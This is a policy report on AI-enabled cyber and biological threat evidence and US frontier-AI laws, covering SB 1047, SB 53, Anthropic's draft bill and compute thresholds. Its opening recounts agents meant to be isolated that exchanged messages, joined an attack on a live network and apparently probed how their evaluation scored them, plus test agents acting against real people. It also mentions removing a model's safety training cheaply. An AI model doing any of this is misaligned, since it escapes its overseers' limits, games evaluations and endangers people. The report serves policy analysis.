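OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published reports on the incident on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

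This incident is stronger evidence of capability than any result from a cyber range, because the target was a company's live network that nobody had simplified for a test. An outside organisation also investigated the incident, so it is better corroborated than GTG-1002. However, OpenAI had left its safeguards off and was running the agents in very large numbers, conditions that few attackers could reproduce.

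The incident shows what a person might achieve with an equally capable model that had no safeguards. But no person directed the attack, so it is not evidence of misuse. It can't show how often criminals try to use such models, whether they could get past the safeguards on a public product, or how much the models would add to their existing skills. Members of Congress introduced bills in response.

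In August AISI reported another such case, in which agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the size of the initiative at more than $100 million.

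Glasswing is based on the idea that defenders have some advantages if they get a head start. A software company has its own source code and can search it for flaws before selling the product. When it fixes a flaw, the fix protects every customer who installs it. AISI notes that by May, defenders were reporting significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. Government defenders have also been trying out the models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC, describes work on using frontier models safely to defend government systems.

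The head start may be short. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI doubted Anthropic's alarm because GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That similarity also means that one company can't keep a capability scarce for long by restricting its own model. Anthropic itself released a slightly stronger model, Mythos 5, two months after the first announcement.

According to Help Net Security, Haigh estimated that freely downloadable models lag by four to six months and expected them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. In 2025, AISI had estimated a lag of six to ten months. AISI cautioned in July 2026 that the narrower gap did not show whether open models would repeat the latest jumps, so Haigh's date is uncertain.

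Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix. The attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited familiar weaknesses, so a project that looks for unknown flaws in major software would have done little to stop them. Haigh advised patching within hours rather than days, and taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. An organisation that can do this may well have an advantage over its attackers, because it can use the same models and knows its own network better. An organisation with old equipment and few staff is worse off when attacks become cheaper.

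Nobody has measured whether AI helps attackers more than defenders overall. This would be hard to measure because successful attacks eventually become visible, but nobody can count the attacks prevented by fixing a flaw in time. Attackers probably gain more in the near term because they can adopt a new model immediately, while large organisations take time to change how they work. Defenders could gain the advantage over several years if they use AI to write safer software and install fixes automatically.

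### How this compares with the evidence on biology

The evidence that AI can do the dangerous work is much stronger for cyber than for biology. In AISI's tests, models carried out a complete attack on a simulated network, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real one. In biology, the best trial used a harmless stand-in for three core tasks, and only a few participants finished them. The cyber results are also more recent. AISI published its Zero Energy results within months of the models' release, while the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025.

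The evidence on uplift is better in biology because Hong and colleagues' trial had a comparison group. AISI tested what the models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. The missing measurement matters less when a model can complete the whole job, because the person then needs little skill beyond getting access and giving the instruction. It matters more for attacks on well-defended targets, where a skilled team and AI together might achieve what neither could alone.

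The known harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks is also small compared with the catastrophes that the new laws describe. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions kept online services down for days, but pensions and benefits still went out, and the department had found no evidence that customer data was lost.

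## How are threat assessments used to justify legislation?

No catastrophic AI-assisted attack has happened, so lawmakers who want to prevent one have to argue from tests, forecasts and smaller incidents. Such evidence can make a good case that the danger exists, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular law would reduce it. California's governor vetoed the best-known early bill largely over doubts that it would reduce the danger.

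### The argument a sponsor has to make

A complete case for a bill has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that can support it | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability exists | Benchmarks, cyber ranges, expert red-teaming | Tests may be easier than the real task |
| Someone could misuse it | Trials with human users, reports of misuse, intelligence on attackers | Few trials, and little public evidence of intent |
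| The harm would be large | Past epidemics and cyberattacks, simulations | Estimates rest on assumptions about rare events |
| Present law leaves a gap | Legal analysis | Older laws may cover part of the problem |
| The proposed duty would reduce the risk | Results of similar rules, analysis of how attackers would adapt | Few similar rules are old enough to study |

The severity of the potential harm is often the easiest part of the case for legislation to defend. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would be very harmful. Legal gaps are also fairly easy to document. The Congressional Research Service notes that a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk biological research generally does not prohibit purely computational work, even on software that could help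 design new biological agents. The November policy on synthesis screening does not necessarily bind AI developers either.

In biology, the case for legislation usually includes only weak evidence that people will misuse AI. The best trial found no clear benefit to novices, and there is little public evidence that anyone skilled intends an attack. Misuse is easier to establish for cyberattacks, because attackers already use AI. In both fields, it is difficult to show that a law would prevent attacks. For example, a test showing that a model can take over a network is not evidence that requiring its developer to publish a safety plan would prevent an attack.

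### California's veto and second attempt

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which aimed to stop people from using large AI models to cause "critical harms". *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that these included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the bill would have required developers to adopt safeguards and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled.

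In a statement on the California State Senate website, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that AI companies themselves acknowledged real and fast-growing risks, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. The companies were well placed to know about the risks, but their acknowledgement did not establish how large the risks were, and the measurements available in 2024 were limited. OpenAI's and RAND's studies of biological uplift had found no clear effect.

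Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but accepted most of the argument about danger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly to the remedy. The bill selected models by their cost and training compute, so he argued that it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public "a false sense of security". It would also have applied strict standards to large models doing harmless, basic tasks.

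Newsom insisted that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". His own warning about smaller models did not meet that standard, because it was a prediction and he offered no data for it. Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said that leading AI experts had helped write it. His reply did not fully answer the veto, because expert concern about powerful models doesn't establish that size is the right way to identify the dangerous ones.

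Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote its final report in June 2025. Medicine can rely on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is immature, so they advised lawmakers to take a broad view of evidence that includes simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons.

The working group was cautious about what this evidence showed. It adopted the classification in an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which placed AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among risks with "unclear but growing evidence". Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. The working group took no position on any particular bill. It responded to the uncertainty mainly by recommending policies that would generate better evidence, such as public disclosure, outside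 evaluation and incident reporting.

Bommasani and colleagues also judged that the evidence on CBRN weapons had grown between their draft in March and the final version in June. Much of their support came from developers' own reports:

- OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.
- Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
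- Google thought that a revision of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model might, within months, be able to cut the cost of major cyberattacks about tenfold.

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law adopts key elements of the working group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws and policies, the legislature praised the group's principles and said "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including through hacking and biological attacks. It also found that some developers' voluntary reports were too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public.

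In SB 53, the legislature addressed Newsom's point about smaller models only by noting that they might become dangerous and require another law. The bill's requirements still fit the evidence better than SB 1047's did. SB 53 mainly makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. To justify that, the legislature had to show a plausible danger and a lack of reliable information, but not that a specific safeguard would stop an attack.

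### The letter after Mythos

On 13 May 2026, 35 members of the U.S. House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. They were responding to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview a month earlier. They wrote that, "according to Anthropic", the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They added that more than 99% of the flaws remained unpatched, citing the company's account in a footnote.

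The members did not cite AISI's test of Mythos, which had come out in April. The test would have given them independent evidence that the model could carry out a long attack, although it could not confirm the number of flaws.

They made seven requests, including a plan to handle a surge of vulnerability reports and a voluntary system to give trusted defenders early access to new models. They also wanted agencies to watch for sudden jumps in capability, and to measure how much it costs to find a useful flaw with a model and how well the model's guardrails prevent misuse. They gave Cairncross 30 days to arrange a briefing and 45 to reply in writing, and asked him what new laws might be necessary. Although the requests were based on one company's claims, they were modest, since most would help the government check those claims or prepare in case they were true.

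Mythos also affected legislation more directly. The Institute for Law & AI, a think-tank, reports that Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that overrode state laws. Lori Trahan agreed to do so, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, preceded the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan had both signed the May letter.

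The White House issued its executive order on frontier models three weeks after the letter, but it is harder to say whether the letter influenced the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials were already considering executive action when the letter arrived. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, questioned whether Cairncross's office was leading the response.

### A company writes its own bill

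In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals aimed mainly at the federal government. It called for duties covering biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Anthropic chose these risks because it thought that the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and that frontier AI could plausibly enable it soon. The document offers little test evidence for that judgement, and the company said it was more confident about some parts than others.

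Some of the proposals depend less on evidence about AI than others. Half of the framework concerns society's defences, such as disease surveillance, respirator stockpiles and faster software patching. Anthropic notes that the biological measures would also help against natural outbreaks and conventional bioterrorism. A legislator who doubts the AI threat could still vote for those measures.

In an essay the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Mythos had made the cyber risk real and that "biological risks may soon follow", according to The Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow*. The members of Congress had similarly warned in May that general-purpose models might gain CBRN abilities before agencies could adjust. Better reasoning may well help a model in both fields, but success against a computer network is not evidence that a user can do laboratory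 work. That success is therefore a better reason to test biological capabilities urgently than to assume they exist.

The framework also called for a way to block dangerous models and listed several options. Under one, an agency could block a model if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the developer's safeguards in place.

By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. The potential harm would have to reach the same level as in the state laws and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

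Showing that an attack is "imminent" would require much stronger evidence than the framework's option did. Developers' most common warning about biology is that their tests cannot rule out a danger. That warning could justify more testing or stronger safeguards, but it would probably not persuade a judge that an attack was close. The government might need intelligence about an actual plot to do that.

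Anthropic's draft bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, told critics that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise its wording on state law, according to a reply reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

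In an earlier post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi accused Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He also quoted a milder critic, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock conceded that weaker powers might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

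Anthropic had its own reasons for that distrust after the June export controls. Under its draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would need a court order. These limits may be a sensible protection against abuse, but they also protect Anthropic, and no threat assessment can settle how much power the government should have.

### What happens to the caveats

On biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that developers' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It leaves AI's contribution to cyberattacks uncertain. Neither statement gives a probability of a catastrophic attack.

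The formal texts in these cases mostly keep such caveats. California's legislature wrote of "concern" about what AI "could" do, although it left out the experts' disagreement over timing. When U.S. senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to Cairncross about the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, they attributed the main claims to Anthropic.

Public statements can be less careful. In the 118th Congress (2023–24), Representatives Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw proposed a bipartisan bill on AI and biosecurity. Vote Smart, which archives politicians' statements, quotes one sponsor saying that without safeguards "AI can be used to design new, lethal biological agents". In a 2026 review, Chan and colleagues still found no published demonstration of AI doing this for a human pathogen.

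### Bills that order an assessment

The Eshoo-Crenshaw bill was meant to ensure that Congress understood the threat, so its sponsor was describing as fact something the government still had to assess. Bills of this kind tell the government to study a danger instead of regulating it. S. 4363, a Senate bill in the 119th Congress, would have the next federal biodefense threat assessment cover the risks of engineering biology (the use of engineering methods to give organisms or cells new functions). According to the Congressional Research Service, the assessment would also consider how to modernise the government's powers and programmes in this area.

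A bill that orders a threat assessment without placing new duties on companies is easier to defend on thin evidence. Its sponsor only has to show that a danger is plausible and poorly understood, not that a new duty would work. Later lawmakers could use the finished assessment to decide where to act.

An agency that cannot demand test results from developers may produce a threat assessment that only summarises what the companies have already published. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to disclose information regularly. Opponents of regulation can also support such a study to delay a decision.

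### Disputes over the standard of evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others objected that studies of misuse often failed to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Bommasani repeated the point a year later in the working group's report, which advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. SB 53 partly reflects this focus through an exclusion for public information like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

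The objection is now weaker in biology because researchers have since run more uplift trials. It still applies to much of the evidence lawmakers hear, such as benchmark scores. In computing, a focus on new information can also miss the main effect, because AI can make familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

Another objection is that much of the evidence comes from companies with a stake in the rules. An alarming result can make a company's model look powerful and strengthen the case for regulations that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, while a reassuring one can keep regulators away. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that companies exaggerate the danger or that they understate it. Campaigners also have interests, and a California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53.

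The usual reply is that developers see their models first and hold the records of misuse, so lawmakers who ignored developers would lose much of the best evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments use this expertise but have outsiders verify it. They cite the tobacco industry, which publicly cast doubt on the harm of smoking while its own research confirmed it. They do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

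Outside checks only help if they are independent. Khan (2026) found in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, under OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, companies would help the government develop the methods for testing their own models. Each company would write its own report and decide what to redact. An annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its safety plan, but not whether the report was complete. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

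Governments have their own evidence, but the public may not be able to see it. The June 2026 executive order called for a classified process for assessing frontier models. Later that month, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, outside experts will find it harder to challenge the government's conclusions, whether it is exaggerating a threat or missing one.

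Some secrecy is justified because details of a new software flaw or a biological method could help an attacker. But AISI's published evaluations show that a government can report what a model achieved without explaining how to repeat it. The members of Congress who wrote in May asked for a system to decide which findings to publish, which to share only with vetted defenders and which to keep in restricted government channels. Khan warns that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified expertise in model evaluations do not yet exist in usable form.

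Finally, some argue that waiting for proof is risky. In a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote, the earlier *International AI Safety Report* described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules, but "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared". Anthropic makes much the same argument for its framework, warning that waiting for a perfect policy would mean having none during a critical period.

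Lawmakers can justify a law without proof that an attack is coming. Suppose an attack that would cost $100 billion had a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss would be $500 million a year. A law that cut the chance by a tenth would save an average of $50 million a year, so it would be worth having if it cost less than that. But a law that didn't reduce the chance would save nothing, however terrible the attack, so a frightening threat assessment can't make up for a lack of evidence that the law works.

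The amount of evidence a law needs should also depend on how much damage it would do if it were mistaken. A duty to publish test results is a fairly light burden and easy to repeal, so a plausible danger may be enough to justify it. A power to block a model needs more evidence, because using it could deprive people of a valuable product. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state law before the federal government had working tests and qualified assessors, it could remove existing rules with nothing ready to replace them.

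## Which AI models do the laws cover?

American laws on frontier AI mainly cover general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and they put the heaviest duties only on developers with large revenues. Lawmakers use compute and revenue because a company knows both before anyone has tested its model. But neither figure measures danger, so the laws can miss a dangerous small model or cover a harmless large one.

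### Why lawmakers use proxies

If a law applied to any model that could help someone make a weapon, a developer would not know whether it had to comply until it had finished testing the model. Testing can take months, and experts may disagree about the result. Training compute is much easier to establish. A developer has to reserve and pay for chips in advance, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use and what they will cost before the model exists.

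*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes setting access to AI systems according to their capability, ranks three ways of estimating what a model can do. Training compute is the cheapest and least accurate, benchmark scores fall in between, and tests for specific dangerous abilities are the most accurate and most expensive.

Revenue and spending tests mostly identify companies that can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety team. A company's revenue is weak evidence of whether its model is dangerous.

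The 10^26 figure is older than the laws that now use it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published in November 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on models above that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply only until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, which it would then update regularly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026), but three state laws and a federal bill have since used the 10^26 figure.

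The order also required reports on computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days and 10^23 in about 17 minutes. The 10^23 limit therefore covered biological models that take very little computing to train.

### The thresholds compared

| Law, order or bill | Status in December 2026 | Model test | Developer test |
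|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None in the presumption |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
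| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | More than 10^26 operations | Basic tier: none. Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
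| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, but voluntary for developers | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | None |

Exceeding the EU threshold creates a presumption, or starting assumption, about a model's risk, whereas the American state laws define any general-purpose model above their thresholds as a frontier model.

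The three state laws are nearly identical on coverage. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the revenue of a developer's parent and sister companies, so a large technology company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply in February stays in the lighter tier until the following January. The FRONTIER Act would instead assess each developer on the first day of every month, based on its last 36 months.

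New York's first version went further, combining the 10^26 test with a computing cost of more than $100 million, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports. The legislature amended the law to use California's revenue test instead, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, predicts that the amended tests will reach only a handful of companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the state's accredited universities when they are doing academic research.

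The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the only one of these texts to measure computing in dollars. Its threshold therefore allows more computing as prices fall, whether or not the models below it have become safer. For example, if one dollar of cloud computing buys 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 10^26. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26, and a developer can use twice as much computing to train a model without crossing the threshold.

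That bill also covers only companies that offer their system to others, while the state laws apply as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model. The difference matters for accidents inside a laboratory. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach.

### Calculating a model's training compute

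A common approximation for training compute is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

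6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only just over a third of the American one. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26. The approximation assumes the model uses all its parameters for every token. For the many large models that use only some of them at a time, only the active parameters count.

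The state laws and the FRONTIER Act also count operations used after this first round of training, for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If the developer in this example used more than 6.4 × 10^25 further operations on this later training, the model would become a frontier model. A developer could avoid this by stopping slightly short of the threshold, although a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is almost as capable as one trained with 10^26.

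### How the tests treat a small developer

A hypothetical young company has trained one general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it. The company paid $150 million for the computing. Over the past three years, it earned $90 million, including $60 million last year, and spent $400 million on AI development.

- **The EU:** The model is 15 times over the line, so the presumption of systemic risk applies if the company offers the model there.
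- **California, New York and Illinois:** The company is a frontier developer, but its annual revenue is less than an eighth of the amount that triggers the heavier duties.
- **The FRONTIER Act:** It passes the $50 million revenue test for a large developer but fails the $1 billion spending test, so it stays in the basic tier.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act:** Its computing cost more than $100 million, but its revenue is far too low, so the bill would not apply.
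- **The June 2026 order:** Its size is irrelevant. The government could designate the model if it did well enough on the cyber benchmark.

New York's original law would have treated this company as a large developer, because it had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

If the company raised more money and its three-year spending reached $1.2 billion, it would become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but not under any of the state laws. Testing spending as well as revenue makes sense because a company can build a powerful model long before it has many customers. But the bill requires a developer to meet both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would remain in the basic tier, even if it had one of the most capable models in the world.

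The revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act is even harder to meet, because it counts only money from the system itself. An expert interviewed by TechTarget called the threshold "very, very high" and thought few companies would reach it. That should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI, but the test also doesn't capture a dangerous model from a company with low sales.

### How compute thresholds fail

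Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to become good at finding software flaws, and that better algorithms halve this requirement every year. After one year, a developer could reach the same skill with exactly 10^26 operations, too few to trigger the American laws. After three years it would need 2.5 × 10^25, and after five it would be under the EU threshold too. Toh and Jain also say that the link between compute and capability shifts as algorithms improve.

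A developer can also copy many of a large model's abilities into a smaller one, a process called distillation. The developer has the large model answer many questions, then trains the small model on the answers. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 0.4% of the American threshold. The laws count the computing used to train a model and later modify it, but they do not clearly include the computing that went into the larger model.

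JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, and that California's law has no such provision. The amended New York law doesn't have one either. A company that distills its own larger model is still a frontier developer because of the larger model, but one that distills a rival's model could escape these laws altogether.

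None of the compute thresholds counts the computing done after training, when people use a model, and a developer could not know that total in advance because it depends on the users. Yet a model may do better if it uses more computing to reason for longer or make several attempts. If it has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 89%. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it usually is for someone trying to break into a computer. They are less useful in biology, where checking a design may require weeks of laboratory work.

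When a model's weights are public, the person who makes it dangerous may not be the one who trained it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. They conclude that a safety test of a published model provides little information about altered copies. Under California's and New York's definitions, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and uses little computing to remove its safeguards would therefore seem to fall outside both laws, even though the original developer is covered.

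Biological design tools generally fall outside the state laws for two reasons. First, they are usually too small. Training a tool with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion units of genetic sequence would take 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which is above the limit for biological models in Executive Order 14110 but less than 1/400 of the limit in the state laws. Second, the state laws cover only models that developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks. A tool built only to design proteins would not meet that definition, however much computing it used. The FRONTIER Act has the same restriction.

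The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that has since lapsed, would have fixed only one of these problems. It covered models designed for biology, chemistry or cyber work even if they were not general-purpose, but it kept the 10^26 threshold, so most small tools would still have been exempt. The revoked executive order is the only text in the table with a separate threshold for biology. Even that threshold would have missed a tool a tenth the size of the one in this example, and it would not have applied to a general chatbot also trained on some biology.

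### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute is useful despite these failures because it gives a developer one number to check, and a regulator can compare that number with chip purchases and electricity use. A developer could make a model underperform on a capability test, but it would find it harder to hide months of work in a data centre.

New dangerous abilities also tend to appear first in the leading developers' models, as they did with Mythos Preview, and British officials estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind. A law that covers the leading developers can therefore give governments some warning of what cheaper models may soon do. But if the rules cover only those developers, nobody has to act on that warning when cheaper models arrive.

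Compute is a reasonable first filter when the next step is more testing. Testing can show that a model caught by the filter is harmless, though the developer loses some time and money. But a dangerous model that falls below the threshold doesn't go on to that testing, so the mistake isn't corrected. Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about small models therefore still applies. His objection about large models that do harmless work is easier to answer, at least where coverage leads only to testing and disclosure.

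Toh and Jain would let compute place a model in a stricter category but never exempt it from one. They would also consider the model's measured abilities, how independently it acts and whether it works in a sensitive field such as biological design. The model would go in the strictest category indicated by any of these factors. This would cover small design tools, but someone would have to test many more models to find the few that warrant stricter treatment. A regulator could limit this work by starting with tools that handle dangerous pathogens.

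### Ways to keep the thresholds current

One option is to let an agency rewrite the definitions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to update them by rule within 90 days and then every year. The department would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, how developers make the weights available, and the need to cover work with cyber or CBRN implications. The department could make the thresholds stricter or looser. This would let the law keep up with the technology, but it would give one department broad power over who must comply, and a company's obligations could change every year.

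The 2024 Senate bill left the power to change the threshold with Congress. At least every two years, the Commerce Department would have recommended any changes it thought necessary, based on whether models could pose CBRN or cyber risks. Under New York's weaker version, a state office will publish an annual report from 2028 that can recommend changes to the law. Legislators would have to vote on any new threshold, which protects developers from an overreaching agency but could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

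Governments can also measure the dangerous ability itself. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) reports that the June 2026 US executive order gave three federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified cyber benchmark and set a threshold. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Models qualify based on their hacking ability, whatever their size, so even a small model could be covered.

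But the benchmark measures only cyber ability, so it would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology. It also can't be used until a model has been built. A secret threshold may be acceptable for a voluntary scheme, but it would be a poor basis for fines, because developers could not tell beforehand whether their models would exceed it.

The best law would probably keep 10^26 training operations as an automatic trigger, set a lower threshold for biological models, and let a regulator add a smaller model when published test results justify it. Developers would still have a clear number to plan around, and the regulator would have to give reasons for adding a model.

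### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Any change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

There are good reasons to let an agency raise the thresholds. Inflation makes a fixed revenue figure easier to reach each year, and cheaper chips will bring more harmless models over 10^26 operations. If the agency can't lower the thresholds, small companies also know that it can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress.

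But the purpose the bill gives for the thresholds can require lowering them. The under secretary must set them to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The under secretary could recognise this and still be unable to lower it.

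Suppose tests in 2029 find that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can give substantial help with a biological weapon. The under secretary could not lower the threshold below 10^26 to cover them. If an earlier review had raised the threshold to 10^27, the wording might not allow a return to 10^26. A careful official might therefore refuse a sensible increase for fear that it could not be reversed.

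The bill's emergency power would not cover models below the threshold, because the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as a power to restrict a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. Congress could pass an amendment to cover them, but the technology might spread first.

States might not be able to fill the gap either. As introduced, the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers for frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether a state rule for smaller models would count as regulating "frontier AI". Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let states keep stronger protections, but a week later she had not published new bill text.

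## When does the law treat a capability as dangerous?

American laws on frontier AI mostly define danger by the harm that could follow: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. They leave each developer to decide what a model must be able to do before it poses that risk. The thresholds that matter most in practice are therefore in company documents, which the companies can rewrite.

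### Harm and capability

A harm threshold describes an outcome, such as a number of deaths, while a capability threshold describes an ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. The public wants to prevent the harm, but developers can only forecast it before release. They can test for an ability in advance, but the test doesn't show how much harm would follow.

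OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale" (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). A model that is skilled at hacking but available only to a few vetted companies might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

The harm thresholds in these laws apply before anyone gets hurt. They determine which risks a developer has to assess and report, and they don't make smaller harms legal.

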